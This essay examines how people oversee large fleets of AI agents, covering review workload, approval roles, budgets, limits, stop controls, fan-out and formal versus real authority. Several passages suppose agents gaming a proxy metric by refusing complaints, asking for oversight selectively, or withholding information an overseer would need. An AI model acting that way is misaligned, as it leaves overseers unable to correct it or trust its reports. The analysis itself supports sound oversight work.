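# Human roles in governing fleets of autonomous AI agents: objectives, budgets, monitoring and meaningful control

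## What a fleet of AI agents is and how people can oversee it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools without a person directing each step. A fleet is a large number of agents that one organisation runs under common objectives, limits and infrastructure. A person can read and correct what one or two agents do, but not what thousands do. The person in charge of a fleet, called the fleet operator, instead chooses what the agents should aim at, how much they may experiment and what they may never do, then watches totals across the fleet and steps in when something goes wrong.

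Fleets of this size already exist. By the AI developer Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Outside the AI laboratories, agent use was more uneven, at least early in the year. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents. The article reported that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface, and that other industries had barely started using agents.

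### Agent, fleet and decision

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a process, or running program: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Programmers fix a process's behaviour before it starts. Autonomy alone does not make software an agent, because ordinary software also runs for years without anyone touching it. Foster describes an agent by four components, written (G, Π, M, E). G is the goal, which may be vague or change over time. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the agent runs. M is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, and E is the environment interface, meaning everything the agent can observe and do.

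Π distinguishes agents from other programs. A program that keeps a company's servers in a prescribed state is not an agent on this definition, because a developer specified in advance what it does in each situation. This matters for oversight because an engineer can inspect a fixed rule before release, but an agent's plan does not exist until the agent has a goal and circumstances to plan for. Testing before release can therefore cover the plan generator, but not the particular plan.

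*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To be included, a system had to do most of a task independently, take a high-level goal and make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions. (A tool is any outside function that the model's output can trigger, such as a database search or a payment.) The Index's definition is looser than Foster's, and more useful for oversight, because a small agent that runs for forty seconds, settles one complaint and shuts down might fail a strict reading of Foster's memory requirement but would still have spent the company's money. Staufer and colleagues also warn that they use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying intentions or consciousness.

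For counting purposes, a decision is one act that reaches outside the model: a tool call, a transaction or a message. The reasoning between acts does not count. This unit is crude, since looking up an order and paying out $400 each count as one decision, and two companies may well draw the line in different places. But these acts are what a reviewer would have to review. A growing share of them also has consequences. Tools that act on the world, for example by changing a file, running a program or moving money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

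### How one instruction becomes forty thousand decisions

For example, an online retailer might use a fleet of AI agents to answer customer complaints. The agents can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. The retailer and its numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary.

Each morning the fleet receives the same instruction, which a person wrote once: deal with yesterday's complaints fairly and at reasonable cost. An orchestrating agent, which divides and assigns work, finds 5,000 complaints in the queue and starts a sub-agent for each. Each sub-agent opens the complaint, finds the order, checks the carrier's delivery record, looks at the customer's earlier claims, consults the refund policy, pays or refuses, writes to the customer and files a note. At about eight decisions per complaint, the fleet makes about 40,000 decisions that day from one instruction.

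Sub-agents can start agents of their own, for instance to examine a photograph of a broken kettle. If an orchestrator starts ten agents, each of those starts ten, and each of those starts ten more, the third level down has 1,000 agents and the whole tree has 1,111, including the orchestrator. Foster points out that a child agent may keep running after its parent has stopped, with its own goal and accumulated context. Stopping the parent therefore does not necessarily stop the work.

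Permissions multiply in the same way unless someone prevents it. Suppose the retailer lets an agent pay out up to $200, and every sub-agent inherits that permission in full. The 5,000 sub-agents can then pay out $1 million between them in a morning without any of them exceeding its allowance. Foster proposes that an agent that delegates should pass on only a subset of its own permissions, budget and scope, and should be able to take them back. Computer security has long had techniques for this, but Foster regards the general rule for exactly which authority, constraints and accountability must survive when one agent hands a goal to another as unsettled.

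### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A person can stand in three positions towards all this activity.

A person in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. Say the retailer's agents propose 3,000 refunds a day. A clerk sees each proposal with the order and the reason, and accepts or rejects it. At two minutes a refund, this takes 100 hours a day, or about thirteen clerks on eight-hour shifts. A large retailer could afford that, but the approval step covers only refunds. The agents' other 37,000 daily decisions take effect without a person seeing them, including the letters to 2,000 customers who get no refund.

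A person on the loop watches the agents and can intervene, but the agents act without waiting for approval. The retailer now has one supervisor watching a live display as five refunds a minute go through over a ten-hour day. The supervisor can pause an agent or try to reverse a payment. Because every refund now goes through unless someone objects, this arrangement depends on the supervisor noticing a bad refund in time and the company still being able to recover the money.

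A person in command sets goals and limits but does not follow individual actions. The fleet operator defines what a well-handled complaint is, caps each refund at $200 and the day's total at $90,000, and reads an evening summary of money paid, complaints that customers reopened, and unusual clusters. If the figures drift, the operator changes the rules. When an agent wrongly refuses a customer, the operator will probably see the case only as a fraction of a percentage point in the summary.

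In practice people combine these forms of oversight. The operator who commands the fleet may still want a clerk in the loop for every refund above $100, so agents pass those cases to the clerk. Handing a case from an agent or an automated monitor to a person is called escalation.

Products on the market at the end of 2025 covered the whole range. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, three of the 30 agents, all developer tools, asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. On six business platforms, people configured triggers, actions and safeguards beforehand, and the agents then ran whenever an email arrived or a database changed, with no human involvement in the task itself.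 One business product, HubSpot's Breeze, required approval by default when a user built an agent, but agents with automatic triggers could run in the background without approval. A person can therefore move from being in the loop to being in command by changing a setting, perhaps without thinking of it as a change of role.

Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their term "operator" can mislead here, because it means the person who directs the work by hand, while a fleet operator is close to the other end of the scale. "Observer" does not fit a fleet operator either, because it describes what a person does while the agents run and leaves out everything that person decided beforehand.

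### Why nobody can review every case

The obvious safeguard is to have people check everything. For a fleet that takes a billion decisions a month, with ten seconds for each, the sum is short:

1,000,000,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 million hours

2.8 million hours ÷ 160 working hours a month ≈ 17,400 full-time reviewers

If 30,000 agents do the work, that is more than one reviewer for every two agents. Even at one second per decision, which is too short for a real review, the organisation still needs about 1,700 people, and at one minute it needs about 104,000.

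The retailer's fleet is much smaller, but reviewing every decision is still impractical. At ten seconds each, its 40,000 decisions a day, or 1.2 million in a thirty-day month, would take 21 reviewers. That allows only 80 seconds per complaint, which is too little time to open the order, compare the delivery record and judge whether the customer is honest. At five minutes per complaint, the retailer would need 52 people every day, and they could answer the complaints themselves.

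Most decisions are trivial, so people should review only the ones that matter, and this is what everyone ends up doing. But somebody then has to say in advance which decisions matter, which means writing a rule for the fleet instead of judging individual cases. Reviewing cases one at a time also misses a kind of failure that Foster describes, in which a series of locally reasonable decisions adds up to a bad outcome. For example, each of 400 refunds of $18 may look fine to the clerk who approves it, and only someone who looks at the refunds together would notice that all 400 went to the same four addresses.

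There is some evidence that people reach this limit well before a billion decisions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their own agents produced. Anthropic is describing itself here, and it has gone further with agents than almost any other company. Still, these employees had to keep up with only their own agents, and review involves more than reading. They responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring pipelines, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

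### What remains when single decisions are out of reach

Foster describes oversight at this scale as a problem of allocating attention, or deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and which behaviour warrants intervention. A fleet operator has a few ways to do this, most of which apply before or after an agent makes an individual decision.

The objective is what the agents are meant to achieve. For the retailer, it might be that customers with a fair claim are satisfied and the others get an honest explanation. A fleet needs a measurable target, so the operator usually has to use a proxy, such as the number of complaints closed. An agent can increase that number by quickly refusing complaints. If agents are then trained or selected to increase the number, the rule for calculating it is the reward function.

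A budget is an amount that the agents may use at their own discretion. Foster distinguishes it from a limit because an agent has to weigh a budget against the value of its goal, while a limit applies regardless of what the agent is trying to do. Budgets can cover money, time or computing power. A less familiar kind is the exploration budget, the share or number of decisions in which agents may try an option other than the one they currently rate best. With an exploration budget of 2%, the retailer's agents could offer 100 customers a day a voucher and an apology instead of the usual cash payment, and find out whether those customers come back.

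The limit is a cap that holds whatever the agents do, so it has to sit outside them. A payment system that rejects any refund above $200 enforces such a limit, whereas agents that are only instructed never to pay more than $200 could still do so. Foster argues for putting important constraints in small trusted mechanisms of this kind, because engineers can verify a simple mechanism far more easily than every plan an open-ended system might produce.

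People can monitor a fleet through dashboards, random samples of its activity, alerts, or another AI system that reads what the agents did and flags unusual cases. Srikumar and Nguyen note that recording every step of every agent is expensive and that somebody still has to review whatever the automated systems flag. Twelve of the 30 products in the index offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit.

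The last control is the stop, which halts one agent, a group or the entire fleet. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop agents in only 20 of the 30 products, and they found no documented stop for four products that ran autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. If one of the retailer's sub-agents went wrong, either option would leave 5,000 customers without an answer.

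Under all of these methods, no person reviews each refund. The fleet operator decides what counts as a well-handled complaint, how many customers a trial can include, how much money can be paid out in a day, which figures a person sees, and when to shut the system down. All of those choices affect the customer who was mistakenly refused a refund for her broken kettle, but nobody made any of them with her in mind. What does the person in charge still decide, and does that amount to control?

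## From managing people to operating a fleet

Suppose the retailer had hired 52 people to answer its complaints instead of running agents. Their manager could not review every case either. She would give them an instruction much like the fleet's, to treat yesterday's complaints fairly and at reasonable cost, and leave the cases to them. Managers have always worked this way, so a fleet operator who never sees most refunds has not necessarily lost control. But the manager can delegate because she knows that her staff fill gaps in her instructions sensibly, usually tell her when something has gone wrong, and can refuse an order, and that she can discipline or dismiss them. With agents, she would have only some of these safeguards.

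### What an employment contract leaves unsaid

In economics, a complete contingent contract fixes the reward for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, drafters cannot foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so designers should treat badly specified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, even when nobody has made an engineering mistake.

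They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. The robot learned its route when the room was empty. When a vase of water later stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because the reward function gives the vase no value. A person hired on the same terms, with a fee per box and no mention of vases, walks round it. Besides the written agreement, her contract includes implied terms that she and her employer both take from law and custom. If she breaks them, she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job, hear criticism or feel ashamed. She can also tell when to make an exception. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the patients regard it as sacred.

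In 2018 this was a fair description of systems that learned from a reward function alone. An agent built on a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about what people owe each other, and would probably go round the vase. The retailer does not need a rule against sending a cheerful voucher to a customer whose complaint mentions a funeral. So agents do fill gaps in their instructions, but the operator has weaker grounds for predicting how than with human staff. A clerk with an odd idea of fairness affects only her own share of the work, about 96 of the day's 5,000 complaints, whereas one odd idea can affect all 5,000 if every agent runs on the same model with the same instruction.

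Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that sanctions such as fines, dismissal and loss of reputation are hard to transfer to AI. An operator can shut an agent down or have engineers retrain the model, which may well change what later agents do, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to deterring an employee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead propose agents that predict whether a community would condemn an action and count predicted condemnation as a loss, roughly as conscience does in people. The proposal is a research agenda with no experimental support, and it would leave the operator relying on the agent's own prediction of blame.

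A manager depends on clerks to report bad news, such as that the new refund rule is hurting people. Software can log everything an agent does, which no clerk would tolerate, but a log is useful only if somebody knows where to look. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an agent's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that its aims match the person's, since a badly aligned agent has more to lose from correction. They also note that this sign could mislead, because an agent could ask often about matters on which it already agrees with the person and go ahead without asking on the rest. Counting an agent's questions therefore proves little unless someone also checks the cases in which it didn't ask.

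The economist Herbert Simon defined authority in 1951 in a way that allows for refusal, since a worker accepts a boss's orders only within a certain set of actions, his "area of acceptance". Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, quote this definition and add that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. Developers train models to decline some requests, so an agent has something like an area of acceptance, but other people set its limits. If an agent refuses an instruction, the operator can reword it or try a different model. If a clerk refuses to cheat customers, her manager has to argue with her and she may resign, but she is still a witness to what she was asked to do, so the loss of such people is a political problem too.

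### Formal and real authority

Even with excellent staff, the person in charge may control fewer decisions than the organisation chart shows. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Differences in information explain this gap. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but doing so is unwise if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

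Their model makes this exact. A boss and a subordinate have to choose one project from several that look alike at first. (Economists call the subordinate an agent, but he is a person here.) The boss investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E; otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e. If the boss knows the projects, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. She accepts his recommendation, because some of the projects are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse. Her expected payoff is:

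E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her investigation

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. He decides with probability (1 − E) × e, even though his superior could always overrule him.

The subordinate could also be an AI agent. Suppose a planning agent sends the retailer's director a plan for the complaints fleet each quarter, with new refund rules and a cost forecast, and she has to ratify it. The best possible plan is worth $100,000, the agent investigates the options properly 95% of the time (e = 0.95), and its plans capture 80% of the available value (α = 0.8). If the director has time to investigate, she might understand the options well enough to choose for herself in 60% of quarters (E = 0.6). The agent then decides in 38% of quarters, and the company can expect $90,400 before the cost of her time. Next year she has twenty such plans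 to ratify, and E falls to 5%. She can still veto any plan and she signs every one, but the agent now decides in about 90% of cases and the expected value of each plan drops to $77,200.

In the model, this director has a good reason to investigate little. Moving from complete ignorance to complete knowledge is worth (1 − α × e) × B to her, or $24,000 with these figures. If the agent improves until e = 0.99 and α = 0.95, the same knowledge is worth just under $6,000, so it is rational for her to investigate less. A better agent therefore takes over more of the real authority, even though the rules haven't changed and nobody intended it. That may be fine while α stays high. But the model assumes α is known, whereas a real director has to estimate it, mainly by investigating the plans she now has good reason to sign unread.

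Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify immediately, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. In a footnote they show that a boss who knows nothing about the projects can still extract hard information by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the projects that would harm her. Even without a full investigation, our director could refuse to sign until she has figures she can check herself, showing for instance that the plan would not have refused last quarter's upheld complaints. A fluent summary of the plan's merits would not be enough, however convincing, because it is soft information. She should also get involved early, since Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the finished annual report usually have no choice but to rubber-stamp it.

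A boss may also delegate a decision but keep the right to reverse it later at some loss to herself. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and a person on the loop is in a similar position. The boss will let a poor choice stand whenever she would lose more than she gains by reversing it. The less she loses by reversing decisions, the more real authority she has, even if her formal powers are the same.

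There is a serious argument for leaving human staff alone. In the model, the more likely a boss is to overrule her subordinate, the less reason he has to find things out, so a busy boss who rarely interferes can end up better off. This effect seems unlikely with an AI agent that works through its task regardless of who makes the final decision. If it is absent, the main drawback of a director checking on her agents is the time it takes her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are less sure about much more capable systems, because an agent that reasons about what its overseer knows might withhold the information she would need to intervene. Human subordinates in the model do this when they are well informed and their interests differ enough from the boss's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such implications speculative for AI.

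### Four roles, and a confusing word

A person's real authority over a fleet is better judged by what she decides, what she sees while the agents work, and what she can change than by her job title.

| Role | Decides | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Who does which task, and whether the result is good enough | Work in progress, and questions from whoever is doing it | Any task, while it is under way |
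| Approver | Whether a proposed action goes ahead | One proposal at a time, with the reasons the agent gives | That action |
| Exception handler | What to do with a case that an agent or monitor has escalated | The whole of that case | Its outcome |
| Fleet operator | Objectives, budgets, limits, and which cases to escalate | Totals, samples and alerts | The rules for all later cases, and whether the fleet runs at all |

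One person can hold several of these roles in a day. At the retailer, an approver who spends two minutes on each refund settles 240 in an eight-hour shift. She has formal authority over all of them, but much of what she knows about each comes from the agent asking for approval. The exception handler opens the order, reads the letters and perhaps telephones the customer, so she probably has more real authority than anyone else at the retailer over each case that reaches her, but none over the rest. The fleet operator affects 3,000 refunds a day when he changes the refund rule, but he doesn't know the individual customers.

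*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a five-level scale of user roles, from operator to observer. At level 1 the user is a hands-on operator, who does the planning and gets help from the agent on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments and asks for changes but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs a password, a signature or help with an obstacle it cannot get past. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

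Feng and colleagues compare one agent at all five levels of autonomy, using the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user searches and reads while the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent chooses the datasets and asks the user for little more than login details and approval of the report's format. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A company therefore chooses how much autonomy to give even a very capable agent.

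A fleet operator fits none of the five levels, because the scale describes a user's part in a single request, while the operator's decisions apply to every request the fleet handles. The closest match in Feng and colleagues' account is level 4, where the user can specify beforehand which actions will need approval. A fleet operator makes the same kind of decision, but for many agents.

Other names on the scale are ambiguous too. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that compares several such scales, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. A reader told that a product works "at consultant level" could take it to mean either arrangement.

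Companies have begun to attach rules to these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. This is a sensible default, but neighbouring levels can differ little in risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money as soon as a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that earns money with no click. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the click gives the user formal authority but possibly no real authority.

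### How far the work has shifted

The best documented case is Anthropic, which has studied its own staff twice. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that employees could then fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly the tedious ones, to the company's model, Claude.

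The report by Wilmers and colleagues, published in October 2026, describes a different company. It combines employment records, usage data, productivity figures and staff surveys with 17 interviews, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* distinguishes two of the report's measures of agents' work. The first covers all agents, including those running without a person, whose hours overtook human working hours for the first time in March 2026. The second, a ratio of six to one in August, covers only the interactive agents that employees direct. Financial Express adds that this ratio was 19 to one in the research organisations.

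Because hours of agent work don't show who decides what, the figure closest to the change of role is the share of interactive sessions that employees spent on meta-work (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems). It rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, a big change for half a year. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* quotes a passage in which engineers spoke of becoming "leaders and managers of agents". But 78% of sessions were still about something other than managing agents, and interactive agents spend most of their session time waiting for a person, so many employees seem to be managers in the table's sense and not yet fleet operators. A count of interactive sessions would, however, miss most people who run agents without talking to them.

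Some people took on more hands-on work instead. Business Today reports that managers at Anthropic doubled the number of code changes they made themselves, and that non-technical employees went from two coding sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Agents seem to have taken over some hands-on work while drawing people into other hands-on work they could not do before.

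Code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. Wilmers and colleagues also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not. The adopters' code output rose sharply, and a separate comparison of AI-written and human-written code found no significant difference in how often people later deleted or reversed it. But the engineers chose whether to adopt, so those who were keener or had bigger projects may have adopted first. The report cautions that more code need not mean better code or a greater benefit to the business.

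The change in hiring may matter more for oversight in the long run. Junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, and around a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers now look for judgement and autonomy in technical candidates and talk less about expertise in a particular field. But people usually acquire judgement by doing routine work first, as Financial Express points out. If real authority depends on understanding what a subordinate is proposing, a company that stops training juniors could find in ten years that few of the many people entitled to overrule an agent know when to do so.

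All of this comes from one unusual employer, Anthropic. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* names four authors, of whom two are economists at Anthropic, one teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management and one works at the software company Atlassian. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, which would change anybody's job, and the authors warn that much of what it does would not transfer to the wider economy.

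Use elsewhere is more modest. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from about 235,000 people, average use was 20 hours a week, but these people were working with the agent interactively, in the one industry that has widely adopted agents. For office work in general, *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) reports an estimate from a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. The workers spend an estimated 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting it. That is 16% of a forty-hour week, and nearly all of it is work that a manager or approver would do. Because the survey covers workers and not firms, it cannot show how many firms run fleets, but workers who spend most of a day each week on these tasks are still far from overseeing AI by setting budgets and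 reading totals.

### When the manager is an agent

The person in charge of a fleet may not manage the agents directly. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. The retailer's orchestrator is likewise the user of its 5,000 sub-agents. It could hold any of the roles on the scale, including approver, so a company could truthfully say that every refund had an approver even if no person had approved any of them.

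In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tried out an AI manager in the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. They added a second agent as chief executive to make the shopkeeper focus more on profit. The chief executive reduced discounts, but it granted far more of the shopkeeper's requests to be generous to customers than it refused, and Anthropic doubted whether it had helped the business. One shop is thin evidence, but the result is what Aghion and Tirole's reasoning would suggest, because a supervisor adds real authority only if it knows or notices something that the subordinate does not, and two agents built on similar models are likely to miss the same things.

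Aghion and Tirole give a reason why human organisations also have layers. Owners sometimes hand difficult decisions to managers whose interests lie between those of the owners and the staff. In an all-agent hierarchy, the operator needs some reason to think that the middle layer's judgement differs usefully from the lower layer's. Otherwise the extra layer gives the operator more approvals to handle but very little information.

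### Widening authority one skill at a time

A sensible manager gives a new clerk authority in stages. She lets him answer simple letters, then issue small refunds, and keeps him away from fraud cases until she has seen how he thinks. The Digital Apprentice proposal would treat agents the same way, with people widening an agent's authority skill by skill.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five levels of authority that would suit this. At A0 an agent may only observe. At A1 it may analyse and recommend, at A2 it may act once a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed the action, and at A3 it may act alone within set bounds. At A4 it may also delegate bounded authority to other agents. The scheme separates an agent's level from which actions it may take part in at all, so one agent can have different levels for different work.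 The retailer might put its agents at A3 for tracing parcels, A2 for refunds above $100 and A1 for accusing a customer of fraud. It would have to think hard before granting A4 to any agent, since that level lets an agent create subordinates.

Someone still has to decide when to promote an agent to greater autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the run with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. If the retailer wants 95% of refunds right, and the agent manages 88% alone and 96% with an approver, then a person continues to approve refunds. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the result, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the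 agent's tools, model or surroundings change. Unlike a clerk's promotion, which lasts for years, an agent's would have to be reassessed after each such change, and a new model version could require recertifying the whole fleet at once.

The last tasks to hand over to agents should be those with the largest expected loss per decision. When a boss lets a subordinate make a single decision that both understand, the boss's expected loss is B × (1 − α), the stake multiplied by the degree of disagreement. Aghion and Tirole weigh this loss against the decision's value to the subordinate, which largely drops out when the subordinate is software. Suppose tracing a parcel has a stake of $10 and α is 0.99, while closing an account for suspected fraud has a stake of $400 and α is 0.7. The expected losses are 10 cents and $120, so the agents should trace the parcels and a person should close the accounts.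 But if the fleet traces 5,000 parcels a day and closes about three accounts, the daily losses are $500 on parcels and $360 on accounts. Having a clerk approve every trace to save 10 cents each time would not be worthwhile, so the operator can recover that money only by finding out what the agents get slightly wrong every time and changing the rule.

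## How many agents one person can attend to, and what happens to approval

Every approval and correction takes a person's time, so one person can supervise only a limited number of agents, however good the agents are. In the 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and others studied this limit in people who controlled several robots at once. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working productively, and their method of calculating it also applies to AI agents.

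### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it back on course, which includes reading what it has done, working out what the problem is and replying. While one agent runs unattended, the person can deal with others:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

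If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, its supervisor can attend to five other agents before the first one needs her again, so her fan-out is 6. Six agents take up all of her time in each 24-minute cycle.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied people in charge of several unmanned aircraft and showed in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that waiting lowers the fan-out. An aircraft may wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If each 4-minute interaction also involves a minute of waiting, it takes 5 minutes, and the fan-out drops to 5.

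One minute is optimistic for a busy supervisor, because requests arrive at random and pile up. Suppose many agents send requests independently, and each request takes 4 minutes on average, some much less and some much more. By a standard result in queueing theory, a request then waits about 4 minutes on average if the supervisor is busy half the time, 16 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time, and 36 minutes at 90%. A company that fills its supervisors' days completely will therefore have many agents sitting idle while they wait for a response.

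The obvious way to raise fan-out is to let agents run longer between checks, but this also gives errors more time to do damage. Suppose an agent goes wrong once in every 20 hours of work, at a random moment, and keeps producing faulty work until its supervisor next checks it.

| | 20-minute runs | 60-minute runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per supervisor | 6 | 16 |
| Agents at work at any moment | 5 | 15 |
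| Average time before she sees an error | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Unnoticed faulty work per hour | 2.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

Runs that are three times as long produce three times as much work and nine times as much unnoticed faulty work. That may still be worthwhile if the errors are easy to undo. The calculation optimistically assumes that the supervisor recognises every error when she gets to it.

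One person cannot supervise thousands of agents in turn at any plausible neglect time. To give each of the retailer's 5,000 agents four minutes, a supervisor would have to leave each one alone for about two weeks, and an agent that settles one complaint shuts down long before then. For a fleet, it is more useful to calculate the workload as the number of cases multiplied by the share that agents escalate and the minutes each escalated case takes. If the retailer's agents escalate 2% of 5,000 complaints and a person spends five minutes on each, the work takes 500 minutes, slightly more than one working day. At 10%, the retailer needs about five people. Staffing therefore depends mostly on the escalation rule, which the fleet operator writes.

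### Where the time goes now

Most people who work with agents interactively are far from running fleets. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds. A user who needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply has a fan-out of 2. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-minute turn would allow a fan-out of about 12 if each interaction took 4 minutes.

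These figures probably understate neglect time, since they record how long agents ran, not how long they could have run acceptably. Anthropic thinks current models could work more independently than users let them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude graded the tasks itself, so the success rate may not be fully reliable.

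By October 2026 Wilmers and colleagues were describing human attention as the bottleneck for agent output at Anthropic. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person's next instruction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead gives the figure as 80% of session delays. That would be a much weaker finding, because people could cause most of the delays in a session that had very few.

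If the figure does refer to session time, an employee with ten sessions open has on average only two agents at work. She is not necessarily overloaded, since she may have gone to lunch with all ten still open. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the company's report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The fan-out formula treats waiting as a loss because idle aircraft are expensive, but an idle software session costs very little. A long wait matters more when the agent has stopped because something is wrong.

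Accounts of how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce also differ, mainly because the time varies by department. Hochstein takes the weekly figures from a chart in the report: 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. The summary figure for non-technical staff is half a working week, but departments range from 30% to more than 100% of one. The engineers' figure is two and a half times the number of hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is more than six million words per person. Much of that is presumably material nobody would want to read, but somebody has to decide which part to read, usually without having seen the rest.

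Agents give people little help with that decision. One engineer in the report compared them to children who all shout equally loudly, with one yelling "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as the child who has cut a finger. The supervisor has to open every request to find out which one is urgent, which adds to interaction time even when the answer is trivial. Hochstein connects this to a much older problem in automation design, that a system needs some model of what people are doing before it can judge when to interrupt them.

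### What happened when reviewers' load doubled

Software companies already had an approval step before agents arrived. When a developer proposes a change to shared code, called a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this step at a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group to allow for general trends.

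The company reached its target in the tenth month, and the load on each reviewer doubled. As AI wrote more of the code, people could not keep up with the reviews, and automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

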